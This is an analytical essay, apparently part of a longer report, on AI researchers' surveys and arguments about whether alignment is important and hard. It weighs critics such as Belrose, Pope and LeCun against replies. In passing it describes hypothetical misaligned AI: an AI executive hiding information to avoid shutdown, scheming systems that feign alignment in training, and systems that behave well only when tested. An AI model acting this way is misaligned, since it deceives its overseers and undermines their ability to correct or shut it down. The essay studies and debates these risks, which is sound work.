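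Researchers mention extinction much less often when they name their own worries. Portfolio mentions a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% gave existential risk as their main concern in answer to an open question. The same article reports that in AI Impacts' 2024 survey, 83% thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years, compared with 46% for powerful AI with the wrong goals and 43% for AI that causes a catastrophe. Grace and colleagues say of the same question in 2023 that they cannot tell whether people called a scenario concerning because they thought it especially disastrous, especially likely, or both. The lower figures for misaligned AI may therefore reflect doubts about how likely it is, how harmful it would be, or both.

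### When do researchers expect human-level AI?

Researchers' expected dates have moved closer, especially since 2022. The forecast date for machines that can do every task moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and another five years earlier in 2024. In the formula, this means researchers' estimates of *a* have risen for any fixed period, so the objection that "it is too far away" should now persuade fewer of them than in 2016.

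How much *a* has risen depends on the survey question. In 2023, respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task by 2047, and the same chance that they would be able to do every occupation by 2116. An occupation is roughly a collection of tasks, so the two dates should be close. If *a* covers the period to 2070, as in Carlsmith's report, it is above 50% on the first question and below 50% on the second.

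Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in a preprint on the 2023 survey, suggest possible reasons why answers about occupations differed from answers about tasks. Respondents may have thought more about physical work when they considered occupations, or imagined employers adopting the machines, although the instructions were to consider only feasibility. Only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption.

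Another difference in wording had a large effect. Some respondents gave the year by which a milestone would have a 50% chance of happening, and others gave the chance that it would happen by certain years. For machines that can do every task, the 50% point was 17 years away with the first method and 34 with the second. AI Impacts gives the two methods equal weight, which is reasonable when nobody knows which is better. In a later AI Impacts reanalysis of the 2023 data, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Tom Adamczewski combines the questions about tasks and occupations and recommends a range instead of a single year. In his summary, researchers gave full automation a 20% chance of being feasible by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103.

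Recent experience suggests that researchers' dates may be too late. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and concluded that AI experts had underestimated it, although they did better than superforecasters. The answers to the fourth survey were also more than 18 months old when AI Impacts published them.

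### Who did not reply?

In a discussion of *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter called lilly pointed out that only 15% of the researchers invited in 2023 responded. She suspected that researchers who don't worry about AI risk were less likely to open the survey and would have answered differently. She accepted that AI Impacts had tried to reduce this problem and had found no sign of it in individual questions, but she was not persuaded that low response rates are acceptable just because they are normal in expert surveys.

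Grace and colleagues found that most groups of researchers replied at similar rates, which suggests that the respondents were a roughly representative mix of those groups. This doesn't rule out the bias lilly described, because nobody knows how worried the people who didn't reply are.

On the Russell questions, if 15% of the people invited replied and 54% of them called the problem very important or more, the overall share falls below half when fewer than about 49% of the people who did not reply hold that view. That is only five points lower than among those who replied. For the overall share to fall below a third, the share among those who did not reply would have to be less than 30%. The claim that "most AI researchers" think alignment very important is therefore fragile, but the claim that a large minority do is fairly safe.

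Self-selection can strongly affect survey results, as an extreme case shows. Organisers of a public event on AI risk at Harvard asked their audience nearly the same extinction question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean answer of 50.5% before the event, about three times the mean among AI researchers in 2023. The paper attributes much of the difference to who chose to attend, but also to changes in the wording and more than two years of AI progress. AI Impacts invites people based on their publications, so its sample should be far less skewed than an audience that chose to attend an event on AI risk.

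The bias may also come from optimism. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that expert surveys may include too many people who are optimistic about what their field can achieve. They would predict early dates for advanced AI, which raises *a*, but wouldn't necessarily expect it to go badly. On the other hand, the survey probably includes too few researchers from the leading AI companies. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts itself gives this warning, because those companies now publish less at the venues the survey draws on.

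### Do the same people doubt both claims?

A majority accepted each of Russell's claims, but the published totals don't show whether a majority accepted both. The share who accepted both could fall anywhere in a wide range, depending on how the answers overlap. In the table below, "important" means a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and "hard" means harder or much harder than other problems in AI. All three columns fit the 2023 results.

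| Share of respondents | Smallest possible overlap | No connection between the answers | Largest possible overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Important and hard | 11% | 31% | 54% |
| Important but not hard | 43% | 23% | 0% |
| Hard but not important | 46% | 26% | 3% |
| Neither | 0% | 20% | 43% |

In the first column, everyone who doubts one claim accepts the other. In the last, almost everyone who rates the problem low on importance also rates it low on difficulty. Of the 46% who did not call the problem very important, anywhere from none to about 93% may also have denied that it is unusually hard. The totals therefore cannot show whether doubters mainly dispute difficulty or importance, even though AI Impacts asked about both. The 46% also includes people who called the problem moderately important, so many of the group are hardly critics.

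The individual answers could settle this. In the consent form for the 2022 survey, AI Impacts (2022) promised to release an anonymised dataset. For the 2023 survey, *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* announced open-source code by Adamczewski for analysing the data. If the public files keep each person's answers to the three Russell questions together, anyone could fill in the real table by counting. It would be most useful to count how the people who said that Russell's argument does not point at a real or important problem rated the problem's difficulty and the value of working on it today.

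Even the full table would cover only general AI researchers, because AI Impacts has not put the Russell questions to a matching sample of safety researchers. The closest comparison comes from a 2022 forecasting study by Karger and colleagues, which Grace and colleagues summarise. The median estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38% among 88 superforecasters, 3% among a group of AI experts and 4.75% among 15 specialists in existential risk in general. The last group is very small, and a single probability of extinction again doesn't separate how hard people think the problem is from how much they think it matters.

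Specialists have rated importance and the prospects for progress separately, but only for particular research topics. *Expert Survey* (2025) asked experts to rate areas of research on AI reliability and security for importance and tractability (how much progress a given effort could make), then multiplied the two ratings to find the most promising areas. The experts rated eight areas as highly important but not tractable for a two-year, $10 million project. Like the wider group of researchers who answered the Russell questions, these specialists can consider a problem very important without thinking it the best use of the next grant.

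## What reasons do sceptical researchers give when asked?

AI Impacts asked researchers to rate the alignment problem, but not to explain their ratings. Severin Field designed a survey to find out why AI experts see the danger so differently, and published it in February 2025 as *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written NeurIPS conference papers, and 111 (about 10%) replied. To qualify, people needed a peer-reviewed paper or at least a year of postgraduate experience in a machine-learning job.

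Field used the language model Claude to extract the main objections from transcripts of 42 interviews that Vael Gates held with AI researchers in 2022, then turned the top nine into survey statements. Respondents rated each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Several statements mention artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Field defined as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

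### Priority and technical objections

Field grouped the statements using a taxonomy from an earlier paper by Roman Yampolskiy. Priority objections concern how much AI safety work matters compared with other issues, while technical objections concern whether AGI and its dangers are feasible. Despite their names, these categories don't match the distinction between importance and difficulty. Field classes "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about" as a priority objection, and doubt that existing methods can produce AGI as a technical one. Both are reasons to set *a* low, so both concern importance in the formula. Ben, the engineer who hardly expects advanced AI, would raise both for that reason.

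Field also classes the claim that catastrophic risks are overstated as a priority objection. People could agree with that claim because of a low *a*, *f* or *S*, and Ana and Ben would both agree with it. The only statements that come close to addressing difficulty are the technical ones about how AI systems will behave and whether people can switch them off. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy divide the objections more finely, with one group for claims that the danger is too far off and another for claims that something else should come first. This makes it easier to tell a doubt about *a* from a judgement about priority.

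The table gives the average rating in each professional group, starting with the widest gap between academics and safety researchers.

| Statement | Mainly about | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | *a*, *f* and *S* together | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 | 1.70 |
| We can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | Containment | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 | 1.64 |
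| AGI is too far away to worry about | *a* | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 | 1.32 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | *a* | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 | 1.17 |
| Some AIs may have welfare we should care about | Neither | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 | 1.00 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | *a*, *f* and *S* together | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 | 0.76 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | *f* | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 | 0.52 |
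| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge | *f* | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 | 0.36 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | Priority | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 | 0.15 |

The groups disagree most about whether the risks are overstated, which Field calls a priority objection, and about whether people can always turn AI systems off, which Field calls a technical one. Since each label covers one of these disagreements, the labels do little to show which kind of doubt divides the groups.

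On Field's individual statements, academics were nearly as inclined as safety researchers to expect advanced AI to develop a drive to preserve itself, but they were much more confident that people could switch it off. The disagreement about difficulty is therefore larger if containment counts as part of the problem. The superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's report differed from him in a similar way, because they expected people to contain the failures. Field's two groups also differed by more than a point on both statements about whether AGI is coming, so they clearly disagree about importance as well.

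These comparisons rest on very few safety researchers. The career percentages that Field reports are consistent with 86 answers, eight of them from safety researchers, and the averages for that group are consistent with only seven people. Most of them had taken part in the Cambridge fellowship where Field ran the survey, so they may have learned from the same teachers and readings. If their answers varied as much as everyone else's, each of their averages would typically be off by nearly half a point. The widest gaps are too large for that error to explain, but the order of the gaps is unreliable.

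Many of the sceptics in the survey were sympathetic to safety work. Of all respondents, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least 20% agreed with both. People in industry were the most likely to call the risks overstated, but the least likely to call safety work a waste of time.

### What researchers say in their own words

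The interviews behind Field's statements took place in February and March 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, spoke to 97 AI researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each. According to *Interviews*, the website that publishes the results, Gates picked 92 of them at random from submissions to NeurIPS or ICML in 2021 and found the other five through recommendations.

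Gates first asked whether and when AI would become general enough to replace people in all current jobs. Gates then described an AI chief executive told to maximise profit without exploiting anyone, and asked about two arguments. The first was that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. The second was a version of instrumental convergence, in which the AI chief executive leaves information out of its memos so that people will approve its plans instead of shutting it down.

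Fifty-five researchers accepted the alignment argument at some point in the conversation, and 40 never did. The table sorts the main reasons for doubt or for staying out of the field, and includes the number of researchers who gave each reason where Gates's team counted them.

| Kind of doubt | Reason | How many |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | Developers will solve alignment in the normal course of their work | Common |
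| Difficulty | People will test the systems and catch problems before release | Common |
| Difficulty | Designers will not choose objectives that cause the problem | Common |
| Difficulty or stakes | Alignment does not have to be perfect | Common |
| Stakes | Humans have alignment problems too, so AI may be no worse | Common |
| Importance | Humanity will never develop AGI | 22% of all interviewees |
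| Importance | Misuse of AI is a bigger worry than misaligned AGI | 17 |
| Importance | Other large-scale risks are more dangerous | 11 |
| Priority | It is someone else's problem, or outside my skills and interests | Common among those who did not want to work on it |

Most of the common reasons researchers gave for rejecting the alignment argument concern how hard the problem is, partly because of how Gates asked. The argument starts with a highly intelligent system, and researchers who doubted that anyone would build one had usually said so already, when Gates asked about dates. The sorting was also rough, because one person categorised most of the answers, nobody checked all of them, and the category "solved in the normal course of work" covered a wide mixture of replies.

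A few months later, *Why EAs are skeptical about AI Safety* (Trötzmüller, 2022) reported on interviews with 22 sceptics from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money. Many of its members consider AI risk one of the world's most important problems. Trötzmüller advertised in the movement's online groups for people who thought the concern was overblown, and interviewed only those who found it implausible that AGI could cause human extinction or who thought AI safety was overrated within the movement. Trötzmüller wanted a wide range of arguments and did not count how often each one came up.

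Several interviewees thought alignment would be easy. One said developers could simply define a system's objective so that it would not gather more resources. Another argued that a machine-learning system could not learn to avoid shutdown unless its training had penalised shutdown. Others pointed to human supervision. They said companies would have people review an AI's plan before anyone carried it out, and that if an AI tried to bribe one operator, several others would be watching.

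At least one interviewee thought the opposite, that alignment was impossible because human goals conflict and keep changing. These sceptics disagree completely about *f*, yet they all passed Trötzmüller's screening questions.

### Too far away

Well before these interviews, AI researchers had raised doubts about whether advanced AI was near. In its 2016 survey, AI Impacts asked some of them to what extent people's concerns about AI came from misunderstandings of AI research, and which misunderstandings mattered most. Grace (2017), in *What do ML researchers think you are wrong about?*, reports that 118 people answered the first question, most of whom blamed misunderstandings to a large extent, and that 74 people wrote an explanation in response to the second.

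Grace thought that three of the main types of explanation expressed a single view, that AI systems do well on a few precisely specified tasks but often fail on slight variations of them, so researchers are a very long way from human-level AI. Even a machine that could manage the life of a rat seemed "wildly ambitious". Grace deferred to the researchers and tentatively concluded that general AI was probably further off than she had believed.

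In 2022, 75% of Gates's interviewees said at some point in their interviews that humanity would develop AGI. Of these, 32% expected it within 50 years, 40% in 50 to 200 years and 18% later, while 28% gave a very wide range. (Some gave more than one answer.) Those who thought it would never happen most often said they could not see it coming from current progress.

Trötzmüller's interviewees gave more detailed reasons. Some thought that current methods lacked something evolution had given humans. Others thought that engineers would have to understand the brain first, or that chips would use too much power. One interviewee, a translator, had heard people predict for decades that machines would take over the job and was still correcting the machines' mistakes. Another, who worked in medicine, did not believe that a computer would ever produce its own reasonable forecast of when AGI would arrive.

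These objections date from 2016 and 2022, and many depended on what AI systems could not do at the time. The researchers who raised them may well have changed their minds. The general doubt was still common when Field ran the later survey: 42% agreed that AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about, and only 27% thought existing methods could produce it. Even those answers are from before February 2025, and progress in AI should affect doubts about *a* the most.

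### Someone else's job

Gates also asked researchers whether they would work on alignment. Of the 55 who answered, 13 were interested in principle, but nearly all of these needed to learn more first, or wanted a specific research question or some incentive. Those who were not interested said they had other priorities and skills, or were too far from the leading edge of AI to be useful. Some would have needed to see examples of the problem in existing systems. Many researchers also assumed that governments, AI companies or society in general would keep things under control.

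Fifty researchers gave an opinion on the alignment argument and also said whether they would work on alignment. Of those who rejected the argument, 31% were interested, compared with 24% of those who accepted it. Another 8% of those who accepted it already worked in the field. Accepting that alignment is a real problem apparently did little to make people want to work on it. AI Impacts found the same gap with the Russell questions.

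The comparison is flawed because Gates tended to skip the question with people who had rejected the arguments, to avoid frustrating them. The sceptics who answered were probably more open-minded than the rest. Still, there was less of this selection among researchers who accepted the argument, and about two thirds of them did not want to work on the problem.

The members of the effective altruism movement had more to say about priority, because the movement compares causes. One felt that the people already working on AI safety were good enough to prevent the danger. Another thought that small research institutes could achieve little without access to the models inside companies such as OpenAI and DeepMind, and wanted donors to try to influence those companies instead. A third compared prizes for essays about imaginary AI futures with the number of children's lives the same money could save.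 In terms of the formula, the first thinks that existing effort has already lowered the risk, the second sees a low *r* for research at small institutes but not for influencing companies, and the third is weighing AI safety against its alternatives.

One interviewee asked why, if the danger was so great, nobody in the movement was calling for a complete ban on AI development. This is an odd objection among arguments for doing less about AI risk. It mainly expresses doubt that people who say the risk is high really believe it, and gives little reason to think the risk is low.

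### Do the same people doubt both?

The published totals from AI Impacts could not show whether people who doubt that alignment is important also doubt that it is difficult. Field's survey and Gates's interviews each contain some evidence that they do.

Field looked for statements whose ratings were correlated and found two groups. In the first, which Field calls "AI as a controllable tool", people who thought that AI systems would have no goals of their own also tended to think that people could always switch them off and that catastrophic risks were overstated. People with these views generally wanted AGI sooner. In the second, "AI as an uncontrollable agent", people who thought that drives for self-preservation would emerge also tended to think that researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. Agreement that AGI is too far away to worry about was also strongly connected with other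 beliefs. People who doubt that AGI will come therefore seem more likely to doubt that it would misbehave.

The evidence is too weak to establish that the two groups are distinct world views, as Field describes them. Field linked two statements when their correlation was at least 0.25, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. At 0.25, one answer accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other. Groups of related statements also don't show that the respondents fall into groups, because the same correlations would appear if most respondents were somewhere in the middle and only a few held either view in full.

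Among 92 researchers in Gates's interviews, those who thought AGI would happen were more likely to accept the alignment argument, with a correlation of 0.28. Nearly everyone who accepted the argument expected AGI, but many who expected AGI rejected the argument. Whether AGI will happen is logically separate from whether the argument is right, but people who cannot picture AGI may see little point in judging how it would behave.

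A correlation of this size can roughly fill in the figures missing from the AI Impacts survey. If the 2023 answers about importance and difficulty had a correlation of 0.28, about 38% of respondents would have accepted both claims and 27% neither, while 19% would have doubted only the importance and 16% only the difficulty. Nearly six in ten of those who did not call the problem very important would also have doubted that it was unusually hard. These figures are an illustration rather than an estimate, because the correlation comes from different questions put to different people.

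Trötzmüller originally planned to report how many sceptics doubted the risk itself and how many only thought it overrated. Trötzmüller told a commenter that this proved impossible because most people who discussed whether AI safety was overrated "kept referring back" to whether the risk was real. But many of them accepted that AGI could plausibly cause extinction, and some of those who worried about alignment still did not want it to receive more resources.

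### Are the stated reasons the real ones?

People can be wrong about why they believe something, but they will usually give reasons when asked. Field suspects that some scepticism comes less from any argument than from never having encountered the research. A third of the respondents had never heard of the alignment problem or had only heard the name, and 63% said the same of instrumental convergence. Field says 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, but in the detailed results that figure covers only those who knew it at least fairly well.

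Respondents who knew these ideas were more worried. Only 15% of those who knew about scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than people) agreed that we can always turn AI systems off, compared with 41% of the others. But only about 25 respondents knew about it, so 15% is about four people, and the group probably included the safety researchers. None of the seven safety researchers whose ratings Field averaged can have agreed with the statement. If the group included all seven, about 22% of its other members agreed. The remaining difference may be because reading about AI risk makes people worry, or because people who already worry are more likely to read about it.

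Field tested the first explanation with an experiment. Respondents rated the statements, read one of four short texts assigned at random, and then rated the statements again. Three of the texts were warnings: Stuart Russell's explanation of the alignment problem, an essay by the computer scientist Bill Joy about dangerous technologies in general, and a vivid account of the near future by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a *WIRED* article about the misuse of AI that did not mention AGI or existential risk.

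Respondents found Russell's text the most convincing, and concern rose slightly after the reading, but the changes were too small to distinguish from chance. Only 87 people got past this stage, about 22 for each text, and the reading took less than five minutes. The experiment could have detected a large shift in opinion but not a modest one. It does not support the idea that sceptics only need to hear the argument, nor does it rule out that longer study would persuade them.

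The 22 sceptics from effective altruism are better evidence on whether sceptics simply don't know the subject. Two in five had spent at least 100 hours reading, thinking or talking about AI safety, and only one in ten had spent less than ten hours. Trötzmüller sought out sceptics, so this group can't tell us how often people who study AI safety remain unconvinced, but it shows that unfamiliarity isn't the only reason for scepticism.

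Conversation seems to have more effect than a short text. Five to six months after the interviews, Gates emailed 86 of the researchers, and 82 replied. *Interviews* reports that 51% said the conversation had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% that it had led them to do something new at work. The question about beliefs did not cover the direction of the change, so a sceptic who came away with better objections could also have said yes. A lasting effect was less common among researchers who had accepted the alignment argument (45%) than among the rest. In *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers*, Gates thought that being noticeably friendly, knowing the arguments and having a post at Stanford had probably helped. Those advantages may also have made some researchers more agreeable than they would otherwise have been.

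Many of the opinions were not very firm. At least 18 researchers both accepted and rejected the alignment argument in the same conversation. Nine of the 30 who said at some point that AGI would never happen also gave a date for it. When a researcher's position can change within an hour, the reason they give for it may be little more than the first one that came to mind.

A researcher's speciality may matter too. Among Gates's interviewees, 57% of those in computer vision never accepted the alignment argument, compared with 30% of those in reinforcement learning, where researchers train systems by rewarding them. People who have seen a system find an unintended way to earn its reward may need less persuading that this could happen on a larger scale. But each group had only 19 people, and Gates's team compared so many specialities that a gap this large could easily arise by chance.

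Several of Trötzmüller's interviewees explained the other side's views in this way. They suspected that safety researchers had come to believe in the danger because it gave them jobs and status, or in the way medical students imagine they have the diseases they study. The same suspicion applies to researchers who build AI for a living and would rather not think it dangerous. In Field's survey, people who wanted AGI soon tended to agree that we can always switch it off (an average of 3.4), while those who never wanted it built disagreed (1.8). Their views on whether to build AGI could have shaped their views on whether it can be switched off, or the reverse. One sceptical interviewee, after asking for more data on AI systems that had gone wrong, admitted to "a big emotional thing telling me that maybe people will do the right thing".

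Grace suggests that sceptics may report their own beliefs correctly but misunderstand what the disagreement is about. Her impression, which she calls weak, is that AI researchers often assume nobody should worry about a danger decades in advance. When they meet someone who is worried, they think this person expects dangerous AI soon, and reply that it is a long way off. The worried person may agree about the date but want to start earlier, in which case the two disagree about priority, even though they seem to be arguing about *a*.

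Asking directly can sometimes distinguish the two. Trötzmüller asked a sceptic who thought AGI was far away what would follow if it were only 20 years off. The sceptic answered that people should then invest a lot of effort in safety, even if it was unlikely to succeed, so this person's scepticism did depend on the date.

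## Why do some critics think alignment is manageable?

Some critics already expect advanced AI, so its arriving sooner would not change their minds. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a published conversation, LeCun says he has no doubt that machines will one day be as intelligent as people in every domain. Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*, a report of one of his talks, says he thinks this could happen within five to ten years. He compares the risk to that of flying, which careful engineering and regulation keep low. In the formula, LeCun gives *a* a high value and *f* a low one, as Ana does.

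In *AI is easy to control* (2023), the machine-learning researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%. They call this risk worth considering but not the main danger facing the world. Their estimate is far below those of most people who campaign on AI risk, but on Charles Jones's assumptions it would still justify heavy spending.

### Direct access to the system

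Belrose and Pope compare training an AI with raising a child. Parents can reward, punish and set an example, but they can't see or edit the resulting changes in the child's brain. Most children still grow up reasonably kind. Developers have much better tools. They can read every number in a neural network and change it by gradient descent, a procedure that repeatedly adjusts the numbers to improve the system's score. They can also choose the system's inputs, reset it, and repeat a test under identical conditions. Belrose and Pope argue that if crude methods work fairly well on children, these more precise methods should work better on AI.

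Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose*, accepts that developers have this access but doubts that it gives them much understanding. Finding a satisfying explanation for why a language model reliably answers "apple" rather than "banana" might take decades of work, whereas the designers of an aeroplane that tilts left in thin air could probably explain the fault quickly. *Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"* adds that people will probably learn how to interpret these networks eventually, but that the research is slow and they need the answer before they build systems that are dangerous to misjudge.

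Byrnes also rejects the comparison with children. He thinks children become kind mainly because evolution gave them drives such as compassion, though parents get the credit. Nobody knows how to build those drives into a machine. *Some quick thoughts on "AI is easy to control"* imagines an alien child whose inborn idea of goodness is sorting pebbles. Rewards could teach that child our language without making it care about anything except sorting pebbles.

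A harder case is an AI that behaves well in training while planning something else. Belrose and Pope expect gradient descent to remove the plan, because the network could use the same circuits to improve its score. Byrnes answers that a person can keep a secret desire for years without the brain overwriting it. He suspects that brains adjust desires by a cruder method than gradient descent, so his example is weaker evidence about today's language models. *Some quick thoughts* raises an objection that does apply to those models. A capable system with a strange goal may understand that it has to score well to reach that goal later. It would then score as well as an honest system, so training would not push the goal to change. Much depends on whether a hidden plan makes a system noticeably worse at its work.

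Critics and safety researchers also disagree about how likely training is to produce such a system. One argument that it is likely relies on counting. A schemer, meaning an AI that pretends to be aligned to gain power later, could have almost any goal, while an honest system could have only a few. Belrose and Pope (2024) reject this reasoning in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. Gyges, in *Against Doom & Pause AI*, a critic's guide to the literature, likens it to the creationist claim that working proteins could never arise because most possible proteins do nothing useful. Neither evolution's selection of proteins nor training's selection of goals is random.

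The protein comparison is a good answer to anyone who treats the number of possible goals as a probability, but it doesn't show that training selects for honesty. Natural selection can discard a useless protein because it fails at its job, whereas a scheming AI that behaves perfectly in every test passes just as an honest one does.

Belrose and Pope also think human values are easy to teach, since children learn them within a few years. Gyges considers this part of the problem solved, because people in 2026 can convey to a computer what their words mean and what they actually want, which nobody could do ten years earlier. *Some quick thoughts* accepts that a clever AI will find human values easy to understand, but denies that understanding them would make it act on them. A con artist, for example, can understand what a victim wants and still act against it. Evidence that models grasp our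 intentions therefore weakens the old worry that a machine would misread its instructions, but does little to reduce the worry about hidden goals.

To control systems more capable than people, Belrose and Pope rely on each generation of controllable AI helping to control the next. This requires every handover to be very reliable. If there are ten handovers, each with an independent 1% chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is about 10%. To keep the total at 1%, each handover must fail only about once in a thousand times. *Some quick thoughts* especially doubts the step at which overseers less capable than people must control a system more capable than people, because success at lower levels is little evidence that this step will work. Belrose and Pope could reply that no single step has to be so large if developers increase capability gradually and check each system before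 relying on it.

### Goals and guardrails as design choices

LeCun does not share this confidence in language models. In slides for a Harvard lecture, LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, called them uncontrollable and gave a short calculation to show why. A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. If each token has a chance *e* of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, then an answer of *n* tokens is correct with probability

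P(correct) = (1 − *e*)^*n*

If each token has a 1% chance of being wrong, an answer of 100 tokens would be right about 37% of the time, and one of 500 tokens less than 1% of the time. LeCun concluded that only a major redesign could fix the problem. But his calculation assumes that errors are independent and that a model can never recover from one. In *Learning Abstractions* he describes newer systems that generate many candidate answers and use a second network to pick the best, and he no longer counts these as pure language models. His calculation doesn't apply well to systems that can detect and discard bad answers.

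His alternative is objective-driven AI. The system has a world model, which predicts how the world will change if the system takes a given action. Before acting, it imagines different sequences of actions, predicts where each would lead and scores the results:

best plan = the actions with the lowest total of task cost + guardrail cost

The task cost measures how far the system is from its goal. The guardrail cost penalises harm at every step, and the system can't alter it. In LeCun's example, a system planning a trip from New York to Paris starts with the distance to Paris, breaks the journey into smaller tasks such as reaching the airport, and then works out how to find a taxi. Guardrails apply at every level, so a dangerous taxi ride would be penalised even if the overall plan were safe. The system can also plan for the worst case instead of the average one, because its world model can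 represent several possible outcomes.

The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts* reports that LeCun wants AI to have guardrails that include two main ones, subservience to humans and empathy, and many simple lower-level rules, such as not running people over and not swinging an arm near people while holding a kitchen knife. He regards these guardrails as the machine's equivalent of the instincts that evolution gave animals. On this view, an AI would have a dangerous drive for power only if a designer put it in or neglected to rule it out.

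With this design, an engineer could inspect the guardrails directly instead of guessing from behaviour what a network has learned, and could test a plan before the system carried it out. But the alignment problem remains, because someone has to define the guardrails correctly. A rule against running people over is fairly easy to define, while "subservience to humans" is much harder, since humans give conflicting orders and some humans are criminals. The system searches for whatever plan scores best, so it could choose one that causes harm the guardrails fail to penalise. The language model's invented summary of a missing article resulted from the same kind of gap in a much simpler set of rules.

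The world model creates a second weakness. LeCun wants it to ignore details it can't predict, as a physicist describes a gas by its temperature and pressure instead of tracking every molecule. But a guardrail can only penalise harm that the system predicts and represents, so it will not respond to something people turn out to care about if the model leaves that out.

It also matters whether guardrails are penalties or absolute limits. If the system adds them to the task objective as penalties, a plan that improves the task score by ten points and does three points of harm will beat a harmless plan that improves nothing. If they are limits, no gain on the task can justify breaking one. In the slides, the system minimises the objectives together. *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026) quotes a later statement in which LeCun says the system "must" respect its guardrails,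 which sounds more like a limit. A limit is safer, but it can leave a robot unable to do anything useful if every action carries some small risk.

In the same statement, LeCun calls his advice the exact opposite of Yoshua Bengio's. Bengio would make advanced AI more like a predictive model without goals of its own, while LeCun considers language models unsafe because they have no objectives and merely imitate the people who wrote their training text. Both think designers can choose a safer kind of system, but they disagree about whether giving a system goals makes it safer or more dangerous. Nobody has yet built either kind at a human level.

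LeCun's optimism also fits badly with Belrose and Pope's, because they draw much of their evidence from language models, which he thinks developers should abandon. Byrnes also expects the most powerful AI to work differently from language models, and argues that Belrose and Pope's essay would then no longer apply. Such a system would keep learning as it works, as a brain does, so reading the morning newspaper could change it and put earlier safety tests in doubt. If training stays much as it is now, he finds many of their claims plausible, but also some pessimistic accounts.

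Developers could still test a system that keeps learning by letting it learn during the tests and watching what happens. They could also directly adjust the internals of most neural networks, whatever the design. Gyges quotes the researcher Beren Millidge, who thinks such a system will need constant correction and that control theory, the branch of engineering behind thermostats and autopilots, already offers tools for this. The general argument from developers' access to their systems could therefore still apply to a new design, but the good record of language models would not carry over.

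Byrnes's strongest objection is that people may have a safe design and not use it, which is a problem for every technical solution. Someone who wants cheaper solar cells, a military victory or a famous research result may build an AI that pursues that aim relentlessly. Others may reject the safe design out of curiosity, or because they think it wrong to create minds that exist only to serve. Byrnes expects the world to contain both supervised and uncontrolled systems, and does not see how a careful person could put the chance of a catastrophic takeover as low as 1%. An optimist may expect the well-behaved systems to contain the others, as police do with criminals, but showing that alignment is technically easy is not enough to support that claim.

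### Early faults and commercial pressure

Some critics think alignment is manageable because they expect AI to improve the way other machines have. Engineers rarely get a new machine right at the first attempt, so they build it, find the faults and improve it. A company whose product misbehaves also has a strong reason to fix it quickly. This argument depends on the faults showing up while they are still small.

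Several critics argue that people will have time to prepare for advanced AI. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, rejects a fast, or hard, takeoff. It compares the present with the start of the Industrial Revolution, when people could sensibly prepare for an industrial world but could not have predicted electricity. If change comes in stages, people can prepare for each stage once they have seen the one before.

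Gyges gives a physical reason to think alignment is manageable. Training modern AI takes so much computing power and electricity that the hardware would not fit in a basement, where older accounts of AI risk imagined a program rapidly rewriting itself into a superintelligence. Gyges counts perhaps five companies at the frontier, few enough for regulators to watch, but admits that this argument is shaky because future computers or algorithms might be far more efficient.

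Gyges also quotes Millidge's view that ordinary research has a good chance of solving alignment for agents like current language models within ten years. *Why AI risk might be solved without additional intervention from longtermists* records similar reasoning from some safety researchers, who expect the wider field to work on the problem as the evidence for it grows. But *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* (2025) predicted that AI would reach roughly human level in two to four years. If both forecasts are right, the solution could arrive several years after it is needed.

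The aeroplane comparison has a more basic limit, because investigators can study an air crash while other aircraft keep flying, but nobody could apply the lesson after an AI system had taken control for good. *Some quick thoughts* argues that developers can't count on seeing every such failure in advance, since a very capable system might recognise that it is in a simulation and behave well until it could act freely. This objection depends on a system that is already both misaligned and extremely capable, so it gives no reason to think that smaller faults will go unrepaired in the meantime.

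Commercial pressure also works best on faults that customers can see. A company can test whether a program works by running it, but it has no similar test for whether a system would stay loyal to its operators once it no longer needed them. Capability is therefore easier to measure than alignment, and companies tend to improve what they can measure. If human feedback makes a system more convincing but no more accurate, as in the experiment Bengio and colleagues describe, a company could sell more of the product while its hidden fault grew worse.

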